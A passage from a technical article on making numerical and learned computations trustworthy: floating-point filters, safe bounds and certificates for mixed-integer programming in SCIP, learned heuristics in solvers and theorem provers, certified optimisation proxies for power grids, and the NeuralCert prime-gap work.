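and accepts the sign of D if |D| ≥ E. The 3ε is there because each product takes two subtractions and a multiplication, and each of these three operations has a relative error of at most ε. The final subtraction also rounds, but rounding cannot turn a positive difference into a negative one. The much smaller 16ε² covers combinations of these errors and the rounding in E itself.

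| | Clear case | Nearly straight |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | (10⁸, 10⁸ − 1) |
| b | (4, 1) | (10⁸ + 1, 10⁸) |
| c | (2, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Computed L | 4 | 10¹⁶ |
| Computed R | −6 | 10¹⁶ |
| Computed D | 10 | 0 |
| E | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6.7 |
| Result | left turn | undecided |

In the clear case, D is about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as large as E, so the test stops. In the other case, the true R is (10⁸ − 1)(10⁸ + 1) = 10¹⁶ − 1. Double-precision numbers of this size are 2 apart, so the computer rounds R to 10¹⁶ and computes D as 0. Without the comparison with E, a program would conclude that the three points lie on a line.

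The second stage still uses floating point rather than fractions. A few extra operations recover the rounding error of a multiplication, and that error is itself a floating-point number. The test can therefore store R exactly as the pair 10¹⁶ and −1. Since L is exactly 10¹⁶, subtracting both numbers from L gives D = 1, a left turn.

This result is exact because the subtractions of coordinates, such as aₓ − cₓ, caused no rounding here. When they do cause rounding, a third stage adds an approximate correction, which reduces the error bound to the order of ε². If the sign is still uncertain, the fourth stage computes D exactly, as a sum of up to sixteen double-precision numbers. Shewchuk found that determinants that reach this stage are nearly always zero.

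Few tests go past the first stage. When Shewchuk's program divided the region around a million random points into triangles, all 9.5 million tests ended there. A slightly tilted square grid is much harder because many of its points are almost in line. Of about 9.4 million tests on the grid, 121,081 ended at the second stage, 118 at the third and 3 at the fourth. Compared with ordinary floating point, the reliable tests made the whole program 8% slower on the random points and 29% slower on the grid. In three dimensions, the version with ordinary floating point never finished the tilted grid, because rounding made the mesh inconsistent and the program got stuck in a loop.

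A floating-point filter is a test that returns either a sign or "uncertain", and it is valid if the sign is never wrong. Shewchuk's proof of validity assumes that underflow, which happens when a result is too small for the number format, does not occur. Bartels and colleagues give the example of the points (0, 0), (t, 0) and (t, t), where t = 2⁻¹⁰²². The points form a triangle, but t² underflows to zero, so D and E are both 0 and the first stage wrongly certifies that they lie on a straight line. Bartels and colleagues constructed filters whose bounds hold for such inputs too.

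### A safe lower bound on cost

A mixed-integer program is the problem of finding the cheapest plan when some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as how many generators to switch on. Most solvers use branch and bound. They first ignore the whole-number conditions, which leaves a linear program whose lowest cost is a lower bound for the real problem. If the linear program's solution switches on 2.4 generators, the solver splits the problem in two, one part with at most 2 generators and one with at least 3, and treats each part the same way. It discards a part whose lower bound is no lower than the cost of the best plan found so far.

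Hoen and Gleixner point out that a solver can split on any variable and process the resulting subproblems in any order without making the answer wrong. Only the decision to discard a subproblem depends on the lower bound being valid.

Dual values guarantee a true lower bound only if they satisfy the dual constraints exactly, and those from a floating-point solver often do not. In 2004, Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published a remedy that does not require exact rational arithmetic. Suppose the linear program minimises cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and l ≤ x ≤ u, and the solver returns dual values y for the constraints Ax ≥ b.

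1. Replace any negative entry of y with 0.
2. Compute the residual r = c − Aᵀy. For every x, cᵀx = yᵀAx + rᵀx. This is only a rearrangement, so it holds however bad y is.
3. Since y ≥ 0 and Ax ≥ b, yᵀAx is at least bᵀy.
4. Each term rᵢxᵢ is at least rᵢlᵢ if rᵢ is positive, and at least rᵢuᵢ if rᵢ is negative.
5. Adding these up gives, for every allowed x,

cᵀx ≥ bᵀy + (sum of rᵢlᵢ over positive rᵢ) + (sum of rᵢuᵢ over negative rᵢ).

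6. Compute r with interval arithmetic and round the final sum down, so that the computed number is also a true lower bound.

Take the two generators again, with costs of 20 and 30 per megawatt and a demand of 100 megawatts. The first can supply at most 60 megawatts, and this time the second has a limit too, of 200. The lowest cost is still 2400. Suppose the solver returns y = 30.01 for the demand, where the exact value is 30. The residuals are 20 − 30.01 = −10.01 and 30 − 30.01 = −0.01, so the bound is

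100 × 30.01 − 10.01 × 60 − 0.01 × 200 = 2398.4.

A solver that treated the second residual as zero would get 2400.4, which is higher than the true optimum. Correcting for the residual lowers the bound only slightly here. If the limit were 1,000,000 megawatts instead of 200, the last term would be 10,000 and the bound would be −7599.6, which is valid but too low to be useful. With no limit, there would be no finite bound. Steffy and Wolter report in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* that 31 of their 59 test problems lacked a limit on at least one unknown.

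The method is short, but its original publication contained two sign errors. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found them after their own solver had reached contradictory conclusions (*A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*). More than thirty publications had cited the original without reporting the errors. For a small share-portfolio problem with a minimum of −18,000, the printed formulas gave a supposedly rigorous lower bound of about −3,023, which is above the minimum and therefore invalid. The corrected formulas gave about −18,963. A proof guarantees a computed bound only if the program implements what was proved.

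### Repairing an approximate solution

When a missing limit rules out the safe bound, a solver can instead correct the dual values so that they satisfy their constraints exactly. Steffy and Wolter's project-and-shift method does this. For example, three shares p, q and s must be nonnegative and add up to exactly 1, but a floating-point solver returns 0.5, 0.5001 and 0, which add up to 1.0001.

The projection restores the equation but can make a share negative. Suppose it takes the surplus from s, which becomes −0.0001. The shift then mixes the result with an interior point, a valid solution in which every share is strictly positive, such as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Both points satisfy the equation, so their mixture does too, and the total stays at 1. Giving the interior point a weight of 3/10003, about 0.03%, brings s to exactly 0. The solver needs exact arithmetic for this, but it finds the interior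 point and does the hardest linear algebra only once, then reuses the results for every part of the search.

Suppose we add the condition p + q ≥ 1. Together with the other conditions, it forces s to be 0, so the set of valid solutions has no interior. Mixing a valid point into the projected solution then leaves s negative unless the valid point replaces the solution entirely. To repair the solution, we would first have to find that s is always 0. Steffy and Wolter warn that finding such hidden equations exactly can be harder than solving the linear program exactly. In their tests, 57 of the 59 problems met the method's conditions, and 28 had the limits that the simpler method needs.

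A solution is also easier to round to fractions when the valid set has an interior. Any nearby fractions will work if the approximate solution lies well inside the set, but only particular fractions satisfy the constraints if it lies on a boundary or has to satisfy equations. For example, given the constraints 2x + 3y ≥ 1 and 3x − 4y ≤ 2, a solver might return x = 0.588235294118 and y = −0.058823529412, which violate the second constraint by 2 × 10⁻¹².

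Continued fractions can often recover the exact values. Write down the whole part of the number, invert the remainder, and repeat. For x, the whole parts are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the next is in the billions. Such a huge value suggests that only rounding error is left, so the program stops before it and gets

0 + 1/(1 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 1/3))) = 10/17.

The same procedure turns y into −1/17, and both constraints then hold with equality. If a guess fails the exact check, the solver can raise the floating-point precision and try again until one passes. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) develops the theory of this approach.

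Whole-number unknowns need a different repair. Eifler and Gleixner (2021), in *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming*, round each one to the nearest whole number, fix it there, and solve for the remaining unknowns in exact arithmetic. For the water company, this changes z = 0.000001 to 0, which allows no flow through the pipe. If the plan needs that flow, the remaining problem has no solution and the repair correctly fails.

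The same sequence of steps works for other kinds of certificate. *Explicit Separators for Consecutive Levels of Parrilo's Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* (2026) repairs the results of a numerical search to make them exact. A separate program then expands both sides of each polynomial identity and compares them term by term, using only whole numbers and fractions.

### The exact mode of SCIP 10

SCIP 10, released in November 2025, combines these methods. Its exact mode stores the problem in fractions alongside a floating-point copy with its limits rounded outwards. According to Hojny and colleagues, for most parts of the search it solves the linear program in floating point and derives a safe bound by one of the two methods above. It calls an exact linear-programming solver if that fails, or if doing so is likely to save time later, for instance when the floating-point solution is close to whole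 numbers.

SCIP uses a filter much like Shewchuk's to check whether a plan satisfies a constraint. It adds up the left-hand side in floating point and keeps a running bound μ on the error. If the total differs from the required value by at least μ, it shows whether the constraint holds. Otherwise, SCIP repeats the sum in fractions. Eifler and Gleixner observed that most constraints are either satisfied or violated by more than μ, or hold with exact equality, in which case fractions are unavoidable.

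SCIP also derives new constraints during the search, such as cutting planes, which are inequalities that remove fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) computes them with directed rounding, which makes them slightly weaker but keeps them valid. Borst and colleagues also used directed rounding for propagation, which uses the constraints to tighten the limits on each unknown. An ordinary solver has to recompute its running totals regularly, before rounding errors build up. The exact mode can skip this because directed rounding ensures the totals are always valid bounds. Propagation, together with a method for learning from discarded parts of the search, cut the exact mode's running time by 23%.

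Even so, the exact mode is about ten times slower than ordinary SCIP, and three to four times slower than a floating-point version with the same features. Rational arithmetic accounts for only some of the difference. The exact mode also examined about two and a half times as many subproblems as that floating-point version, partly because it cannot stop until the best objective value found exactly equals the lower bound.

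Hoen and Gleixner found that fractions are rarely needed to verify floating-point SCIP's decisions to end a branch of its search. They examined 28 million of these decisions. Floating-point methods alone could verify 94% of them on a set of easy problems and 99.7% on a set chosen for its numerical difficulty. The figure fell to 65% for the easy problems with unbounded variables. About 0.005% of the decisions on the difficult set were wrong, but half of its 50 problems contained at least one wrong decision. A user who wants a guarantee for a particular answer therefore has to check every decision behind it.

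### VIPR certificates

SCIP is far too large to verify, and implementations of exact methods can still contain programming errors. The release notes for SCIP 10.0.1, for example, list a fix to how it checked exact solutions supplied at the start. Because of this risk, SCIP's exact mode can write a certificate in the VIPR format, which Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy designed to be simple to check (*Verifying Integer Programming Results*, 2016).

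A VIPR certificate is a list of inequalities, each with a reason. The checker reads the list from top to bottom in exact arithmetic and needs only a few rules. It can add up earlier inequalities with multipliers. If every term on the left must be a whole number, it can round the right-hand side. It can also make an assumption, and later drop it once the alternative has led to the same conclusion. Cheung and colleagues illustrate this with two whole numbers x and y and three constraints:

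1. 2x + 3y ≥ 1
2. 3x − 4y ≤ 2
3. −x + 6y ≤ 3

The fractions 10/17 and −1/17 satisfy all three constraints, but no whole numbers do, which the certificate proves by splitting into cases. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number turns ≤ into ≥.

| Line | Statement | Reason | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 ≥ 1 | line 1 − 2(x ≤ 0) − 3(y ≤ 0) | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 |
| 5 | 0 ≥ 1 | −⅓(line 3) − ⅓(x ≤ 0) + 2(y ≥ 1) | x ≤ 0, y ≥ 1 |
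| 6 | y ≥ ¼ | −¼(line 2) + ¾(x ≥ 1) | x ≥ 1 |
| 7 | y ≥ 1 | round up line 6 | x ≥ 1 |
| 8 | 0 ≥ 1 | −⅓(line 2) − line 3 + 14/3(line 7) | x ≥ 1 |
| 9 | 0 ≥ 1 | lines 4 and 5, since y ≤ 0 or y ≥ 1 | x ≤ 0 |
| 10 | 0 ≥ 1 | lines 8 and 9, since x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1 | nothing |

Line 10 is false and depends on no assumption, so the three constraints have no whole-number solution. To prove a plan optimal, the certificate derives a lower bound on the cost in the same way and compares it with the plan's cost.

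When SCIP uses directed rounding to keep an inequality safe, the result no longer equals the exact sum of the earlier inequalities, so the checker would reject it. Borst and colleagues therefore use a separate tool to replace the rounded steps in the finished certificate with exact ones.

According to Hojny and colleagues, producing and checking certificates takes no longer than solving. The certificate does not cover SCIP's first phase, which simplifies the problem. The file also contains its own copy of the problem, and a programming error could make that copy differ from the one the user meant. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) uses a second checker, written in the proof assistant Coq, to rule out such a mismatch for one mathematical question. This checker examines only the problem statement. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories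 for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and Wu (2023) check the rest of the certificate differently, by translating it into a logical formula for a general-purpose solver. They have a machine-checked proof that the formula is equivalent to the certificate's validity.

### What a trained network lacks

A network trained to tell left turns from right turns might be wrong only once in a million tests. For the nearly straight points above, it might return "left" with a score of 0.98. A program can trust the sign of D when |D| ≥ E because Shewchuk proved that the sign is then correct for all inputs that avoid underflow and overflow. No theorem connects the network's score with the true direction of the turn, so no threshold on the score can guarantee that the answer is correct.

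A network could still supply the dual values y for a safe lower bound, because the derivation requires only that y be nonnegative, and the arithmetic that turns y into a bound has a proven error limit.

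## Learned components that rank candidates or propose answers

A network that supplies dual values proposes an answer for other code to check, while a network that ranks candidates only chooses which ones a search examines first. Neither network decides whether an answer is correct. For ranking, though, this is true only if the search eventually examines every candidate or has a valid reason to skip it, and practical systems often stop before then.

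### Learned branching

Throughout a search, branch and bound repeatedly chooses which open subproblem to examine next and which fractional variable to split on. Good choices lead the solver to plans with low objective values early, which lets it discard more subproblems.

Strong branching usually makes good splits, but it is slow. For every fractional variable, it solves the linear programs on both sides of the split, measures how far each one moves the bound, and multiplies the two improvements to get a score. Choosing one split among 200 fractional variables therefore takes 400 linear programs. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Exact Classical Solvers* (2025) describes how Gasse and colleagues trained a network to imitate these choices with less computation. The network receives the subproblem as a graph, with a node for every variable and every constraint, and an edge wherever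 a variable appears in a constraint. The nodes pass numbers along the edges, and the network then gives each variable a score.

In *Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one network to make both choices using the history of the search. Imitating an expert's runs is not enough, because the network's own choices soon lead to subproblems that the expert would never have reached. They therefore let the partly trained network guide the solver, used slow expert rules to label the situations that arose, and trained the network again on those. On four families of problems, with 100 standard and 100 larger problems in each, the solver consistently examined fewer subproblems with this network than with either hand-written or other learned methods.

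SAT solvers also have to choose which variable to branch on. In *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (2025), a network processes the formula once and gives each variable a weight, which multiplies the solver's own score for that variable. *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (2025) trains a network on decisions from finished runs, keeping only those that the solver did not later undo. Even with a limited number of calls to this network, the solver needed fewer propagation steps than a standard solver.

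### Why the order cannot change the answer

Suppose a solver is looking for the cheapest plan. At every moment, each allowed plan either lies in an open subproblem or costs at least as much as the best plan found so far. This is true at the start, when the whole problem is open, and every step preserves it:

- Splitting a subproblem loses no plan, because no whole number lies between the limits of the two parts.
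- If a subproblem's linear program has a whole-number solution, the solver records it as a plan. Everything else in that subproblem costs at least as much.
- The solver may discard a subproblem only if it contains no allowed plan or if its lower bound is at least the cost of the best plan so far.

When no open subproblems remain, no allowed plan costs less than the best one found, so that plan is optimal. The search must end if every integer variable has finite limits, because there are then only finitely many possible splits. This argument doesn't depend on the network's scores and would hold even if they were random. It requires valid lower bounds, which SCIP's exact mode provides.

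However, the scores can make an enormous difference to the time. In *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, Cheng and Basu (2026) constructed problems on which a learned rule's scores can be arbitrarily close to strong branching's at every subproblem, yet strong branching examines at most 2n + 1 subproblems and the learned rule at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, where n is a size parameter. For n = 50, that is 101 against more than two quadrillion. Even with identical scores, breaking ties differently can cause an exponential gap. Since the same weights can produce slightly different scores on two graphics processors, a search that finishes on one machine might in principle never finish on another. Cheng and Basu stress that these are worst cases, which do not contradict the good results on practical problems.

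### Learned guidance in proof search

Vampire is an automatic theorem prover. To prove a conjecture, it assumes the opposite and derives new clauses until it reaches the empty clause. At each step it selects one clause and combines it with those it selected earlier. It soon has thousands to choose from, and most of them do not help it reach the empty clause.

In the learned version of Vampire, a network with about 250,000 weights scores each clause by its structure, its derivation and a few simple features such as length. In each round of training, the prover attempts a set of problems and records which clauses were available at each selection and which ended up in the proof. The network then learns to score the clauses in the proof higher. Suda (2025) found in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* that the trained prover solved 20% more unseen problems than with the strategy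 it had started from.

*Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) repeated the experiment on problems exported from three proof assistants, training a separate network for each assistant. Each attempt could use up to 32 billion processor instructions, or about 12 seconds.

| Source of the problems | Test problems | Solved by default | Solved with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
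| Mizar | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 |
| Coq | 5,000 | 399 | 772 |

A network trained on one collection of problems generally solved fewer problems from other collections than Vampire did without guidance. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks had mostly learned to handle the way each collection encodes its problems. A single network trained for 17 days on all the collections did almost as well as the networks trained on one collection each. The benefit of guidance also shrinks when Vampire can try many strategies in turn. Adding guided strategies to such a portfolio increased the number of solved problems by 4.1% overall, and by 12.2% with a time limit of about ten seconds.

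No ranking can make Vampire prove a false theorem, because only the inference rules produce clauses. But unlike a branch-and-bound search with finite limits, a proof search can go on forever. If new clauses with better scores keep arriving, a clause that the proof needs may never be selected. Traditional provers avoid this by regularly selecting the oldest clause, whatever its score. The learned version keeps a single queue ordered by score, and a clause's age is only one of the network's inputs, so nothing guarantees that every clause is eventually selected.

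### When the ranking decides

Suppose a railway must confirm that no two of the 45 trains on a new timetable ever need the same piece of track at once. A neural network ranks the 990 pairs of trains by how likely they are to conflict, and a program checks pairs exactly in that order. If the program checks all 990, the ranking affects only how soon it finds a conflict. If it checks only the top 300 and reports that the timetable has no conflicts, the claim about the other 690 pairs depends entirely on the network.

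A five-minute time limit has the same effect as a cutoff at 300, even if the program has no explicit cutoff. In both cases, any conflict the program finds is real, because an exact check confirmed it, but an answer of "no" is unreliable. The program therefore needs a third answer, "unknown", which the rest of the system must treat as a possible conflict.

Kong and colleagues state that applying a learned search heuristic to unfamiliar data affects only efficiency, not correctness. This is true if the search runs to completion. Under a time limit, the theorem prover Vampire proves fewer theorems when guided by a network trained on the wrong problem collection. A mathematician then has more work to do by hand. If a program searching for attack paths reported a timeout as "none found", its answer would depend on the learned ranking, and a security team could wrongly conclude that no path exists.

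Branch and bound works better when stopped early. Suppose the best plan so far costs 2404, and the open subproblems have lower bounds of 2390, 2398 and 2401. Every allowed plan either costs at least 2404 or lies in one of these subproblems, so none costs less than 2390. The cost of the best plan so far is therefore within 14/2390, or about 0.6%, of the optimum. A poor ranking would leave a wider gap, but the reported gap would still be correct.

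Some systems discard candidates on purpose. Zamponi, Incerto and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Inductive Synthesis for Online Mixed-Integer Optimization*, consider a vehicle that must repeatedly plan a path around an obstacle. Each plan combines yes/no choices, such as which side to pass on, with continuous quantities such as speed. Searching through the choices takes too long while the vehicle is moving, so a map prepared in advance gives one combination for each starting position, and the solver computes only the continuous quantities. An ordinary network used in place of the map might pick a combination that allows no path, and the solver would then report "no solution" although another combination would have worked.

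Zamponi and colleagues rule this out before the vehicle moves. A verifier searches for a starting position where the map's combination allows no path. If it finds one, the program divides the region containing it into smaller regions and chooses a combination for each. Once the verifier proves that no such position remains, every position in the planned range has a workable combination. The path may be longer than necessary, but it still obeys the constraints that safety depends on.

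Even in a search that discards nothing, the ranking also determines which acceptable timetable the railway gets if the program returns the first one that passes the check. The ranking might consistently favor timetables that delay the same branch line, and the checker would accept them unless the specification requires fairness.

### Search code written by language models

A score can only move a candidate up or down the ranking. A language model that writes the search code can change anything in the search, including the criteria for discarding a candidate. The argument that the learned component affects only the order of candidates then no longer applies, so the answers need certificates.

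In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), language models write new heuristics for a SAT solver, which then runs on a set of test problems. A checker tests each satisfying assignment against the original formula and checks a DRAT proof for each "unsatisfiable" answer. Any failure disqualifies the new solver. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) lets agents revise entire solvers, also under correctness checks. Starting with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, the agents produced a family of solvers that outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition. A solver that passes every test can still give a wrong answer later, so a user who depends on an answer still has to check its certificate.

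The certificates can be harder to produce than the solver. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), an agent wrote a complete solver for logical formulas in one background theory. The solver handles nearly as many test problems as the established solvers z3 and cvc5. Its answers come with proofs for Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel checks each step. The proof fails for some problems because the agent did not manage to record everything the solver had computed. Those answers may well be right, but the user has to treat them as unproved.

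### A hybrid solver for power grids

Grid operators regularly solve the economic dispatch problem, in which they choose how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. The two-generator problem is a tiny example. To study risks, an operator might need solutions for 10,000 scenarios in each hour of a day, or 240,000 problems that differ only in demand.

An optimisation proxy is a neural network that predicts solutions to such a family of problems within milliseconds. On average, its solutions can cost less than 1% more than the cheapest ones. But *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) cites worst cases in which the extra cost exceeds 100%, for demands in the same range as the training data.

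One response is to search for the worst case in advance. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this for several grids. For a grid with 300 connection points, whose overall demand could vary by 5%, it took almost three hours to establish a worst loss of about $651,000. For one with 1,354 points and a variation of 20%, six hours of computing narrowed the worst loss only to between $0.58 million and $236 million. Judging the network by even an exact worst loss would rule it out for all demands because of its performance on a few.

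Klamkin and colleagues test each prediction instead:

1. One network predicts the generators' outputs, and another predicts dual values.
2. Repair steps adjust both predictions so that they satisfy their constraints.
3. The program computes the cost of the plan and the lower bound from the dual values. The difference between them is the duality gap.
4. If the gap, as a percentage of the lower bound, is within the user's tolerance, the program returns the plan. Otherwise, a conventional solver solves the problem.

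The two generators have limits of 60 and 200 megawatts and costs of 20 and 30 per megawatt, and demand is 100 megawatts. If the network predicts outputs of 58 and 2, the total is 40 too low. The generators have 2 + 198 = 200 megawatts to spare, so the repair moves each of them 40/200, or 20%, of the way from its predicted output to its limit. This gives outputs of 58.4 and 41.6, at a cost of 2416.

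Suppose the other network predicts a dual value of 29.9 for the demand. The residuals are −9.9 and 0.1. The second is positive this time, so it counts at the generator's lower limit of zero, and the formula of Neumaier and Shcherbina, without the interval arithmetic, gives the lower bound

100 × 29.9 − 9.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 2396.

The gap is 20, or 0.83% of the bound. With a tolerance of 1% the program returns the plan, and with 0.5% it calls the solver. The true optimum is 2400, so the plan is actually 0.67% too expensive. A worse dual prediction of 30.5 would lower the bound to 2320 and raise the gap to 4.1%. The program would then reject the same plan and call the solver, which takes extra time but does no other harm.

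Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024), in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, prove that this formula gives the best bound obtainable from the predicted values when every unknown has finite limits, and they extend the method to other convex problems.

### Speedups and fallback rates

Klamkin and colleagues compared their hybrid with a conventional solver on 24 processors, assuming the work divides perfectly among them. The table shows how many times faster the hybrid was at each of three tolerances.

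| Connection points | Power lines | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 1,991 | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | 4,582 | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | 16,049 | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

Training penalised only the part of a gap above 1%, so it did not push these networks to reduce gaps any further. This explains the poor result for the smallest grid at 0.5%. Networks trained to reduce the whole gap reached a speedup of 168 on that grid at 0.5%, but only 589 at 1%.

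Klamkin and colleagues report speedups rather than fallback rates, but the running times allow an estimate. For the largest grid, the conventional solver takes 711.2 seconds to solve all 240,000 problems, and the networks take 0.64. A speedup of 925 means a total of about 0.77 seconds, which leaves 0.13 seconds for the fallback, or about 0.02% of the solver's full workload. If the rejected problems were of average difficulty, there were at most about 40. At 2%, the fallback takes almost no time. For the smallest grid at 0.5%, the solver still does about half of its original work.

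These figures exclude training, which took 70 minutes for the largest grid. The conventional solver finishes the whole batch in 12 minutes, so the hybrid starts to save time after about six batches.

### A gap computed on a graphics processor

The hybrid's guarantee holds for real-number arithmetic. Klamkin and colleagues run the networks, repairs and cost calculations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on a graphics processor. They use neither exact arithmetic nor a proved allowance for rounding. No separate program tests the repaired plan, because the repair formula satisfies the constraints by construction.

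In floating point, it satisfies them only approximately. PyTorch computes in float32 unless the user chooses another format. For the largest grid's 1,445 generators, the computed total can then differ from the true one by up to 0.009% under the standard bound. A grid can absorb such a small mismatch between supply and demand. The gap is harder to judge, because the cost includes a penalty of 150,000 for each unit by which a line exceeds its limit, so an error of 0.001 in one computed flow can change the cost by 150.

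Rounding errors are probably far smaller than 1% of the cost in most of these problems, so the test seems adequate for simulating a market. A safety claim needs a guarantee, so the program would have to compute the lower bound with directed rounding, bound the plan's cost from above in the same way, and check the plan's constraints with a stated margin. This extra work would reduce the speedup somewhat, since the networks take less than a second for the whole batch.

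Because the problem penalizes overloads instead of forbidding them, a plan that overloads a line can still pass the gap test and be accepted. An operator who cannot tolerate any overload has to forbid overloads in the specification. The cost gap matters for the operator's budget, but safety depends on the constraints, which the hybrid uses as given.

### NeuralCert and the score above 8

When the hybrid rejects a plan, a conventional solver can supply another, but research mathematics usually has no such fallback. *NeuralCert* (Roeling, 2026) used networks to look for functions that prove facts about gaps between prime numbers.

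The underlying method comes from James Maynard and Terence Tao. For each whole number k there is a constant Mₖ, and every suitable function of k variables gives a ratio that is at most Mₖ. Any such function therefore gives a lower bound on Mₖ, just as any allowed dual values give a lower bound. If Mₖ is above 8, there are infinitely many groups of three primes within a certain distance of one another, and this distance is shorter for smaller k. The same holds for groups of four primes if Mₖ is above 12.

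The network proposes a function in floating point. A separate program replaces it with polynomials whose coefficients are fractions. The ratio is then also a fraction, and the program computes it exactly. Because the whole numbers are very large, the program works only with their remainders after division by many different primes, then reconstructs the numbers from those remainders. For instance, 18 is the only whole number from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 7. A proved limit on the size of the result determines how many primes the program needs.

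For k = 25, this route gave a certified bound of 3.3221511, slightly above the earlier reference value of 3.3221426. Near k = 3600, the network found a function with a score of 8.1376, which would have passed the threshold for three primes. The exact reconstruction failed, even though the score did not change when Roeling refined the numerical grid and stayed below the proved upper limit of about 8.19.

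The cause was a mistake in the program that scored the candidates. It mishandled a change of coordinates for very narrow functions, which inflated their scores. Because the search rewarded high scores, it moved towards the functions with the largest errors. Rounding contributed little, and evaluating the same faulty formula in exact fractions would still have given the wrong value. The certifying program exposed the mistake because it shared no evaluation code with the search. A checker that reuses the training score would share its faults, and training on that score can easily steer a network towards them.

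Mistakes in passing a proposal to the exact program had milder effects. For k = 53, the search reported 3.994, but the exact program certified only 3.594 because it had received the coefficients in the wrong coordinates. After Roeling corrected the coordinates, the program certified 3.9944. For k = 500, an 11-hour computation certified a bound of 0.000089 instead of about 4.19 because rounding had removed small but essential coefficients. The two weak bounds were true, since every function gives a valid lower bound, but they were of little use.

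Roeling improved the prime-gap bounds by adjusting the single number c in the function 1/(c + (k − 1)t), which mathematicians had already tried for this purpose. This method does not use the neural network or any values from it. Roeling evaluated the function in ball arithmetic, which stores each number with a proved limit on its error. This showed that M₃₆₅₅ is above 8, so infinitely many groups of three primes span at most 33,118. The best earlier bound was about twelve times as large.

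### Proofs checked in Lean

For pairs of primes, other researchers made faster progress in 2026. They lowered the distance within which infinitely many pairs are proven to lie from 246 to 240, then to 212 and 186. Roeling reports that the last two results come with Lean proofs and that one of them is credited to an automated system. The work is divided as in NeuralCert, but the Lean proofs cover more than Roeling's certificates, which confirm a numerical inequality and rely on ordinary mathematical text to connect it to the primes. Roeling calls a machine-checked proof the stronger guarantee.

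Lean can also check each step while a network is still searching for a proof. Kong and colleagues cite BFS-Prover-V2, which works this way and solved 95% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard collection. Kimina-Prover solved about 53% with one attempt per problem. Kong and colleagues present the difference as evidence for building the checker into the search, but the two systems use different networks and BFS-Prover-V2 gets many attempts per problem, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to Lean. When a search of this kind fails, it yields no proof rather than a false one, as with the 5% of problems that BFS-Prover-V2 did not solve.

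### Propose, verify and fall back

Kong and colleagues describe a general loop for problems with exact constraints. A network proposes an answer, and a checker tests it. If the answer passes, the loop returns it. If not, the checker lists the violations (for example, two cells in the third row both contain a 5), and the network uses the list to try again. After a fixed number of attempts, a complete solver takes over.

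The proof that the loop never returns an answer that violates the constraints takes only a few lines. The loop returns either an answer the checker has just accepted or the result of a correct solver, which satisfies the constraints or proves that no answer can.

The solver's answer, however, does not go through the checker. Philipp's four solvers that wrongly reported "no solution" are a reason to check that answer too, along with a certificate. Kong and colleagues also suggest returning a safe template, an answer prepared in advance, if the check runs out of time. Their proof does not cover the template, so someone would have to show separately that it is acceptable for the problem at hand.

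The same caution applies to their examples from other fields. On one set of programming tasks, feedback from tests that a language model had written itself raised its success rate from 80% to 91%. The remaining 9% of programs were still wrong, because a program can pass its tests without being correct. For a delivery-routing problem, ten rounds of correction reduced the share of invalid routes from 38% to 0.03%. The proof guarantees zero, but reaching zero would take a fallback that always finds a valid route.

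### What a poor proposer costs

If the checker rejects most proposals, the network may seem pointless. Whether it is depends on two running times. Let N be the time for the network and the check together, S the solver's time, and p the fraction of proposals that the checker accepts. A problem then takes on average

N + (1 − p)S,

which is less than S exactly when p is greater than N/S.

For the largest power grid, N/S is 0.64/711.2, or about 0.09%. Leaving training aside, the networks would save time even if the checker accepted only one plan in a thousand. For Sudoku, by contrast, Kong and colleagues put the network's time at about 10 milliseconds and a conventional solver's at about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles, so N/S is about 240. Since p cannot exceed 1, even a perfect network would make the system slower than the solver alone. Kong and colleagues calculate that 10.5% of the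 harder puzzles would need the fallback with AKOrN as the proposer, but here the fallback is much faster than the network.

Where no fallback exists, a poor proposer reduces coverage instead of increasing run time. Vampire leaves more theorems unproved, and NeuralCert certifies a bound too weak to use, but neither produces a false result.

Rejections can also cluster in time, which the average does not show. In a hybrid system built on SATNet, moving to emptier Sudoku grids would have raised the share of puzzles sent to the solver from under 2% to almost 97%. Something similar could happen to a power company when a heatwave pushes demand outside the range of the training data. Each problem would then take N + S, longer than with the solver alone, and thousands of them would reach the solver at the same time. A company that had bought only enough computers for the usual 0.02% would still get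 correct plans, but they might arrive too late to use.

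## Proving a learned function correct for all inputs

A power company that receives a bad plan has time to run a conventional solver instead. An aircraft on a collision course may not have time, and there may be no fallback that is safe from every position. Engineers can instead try to prove before the flight that the network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated region. If they succeed, the network can operate without a fallback in that region.

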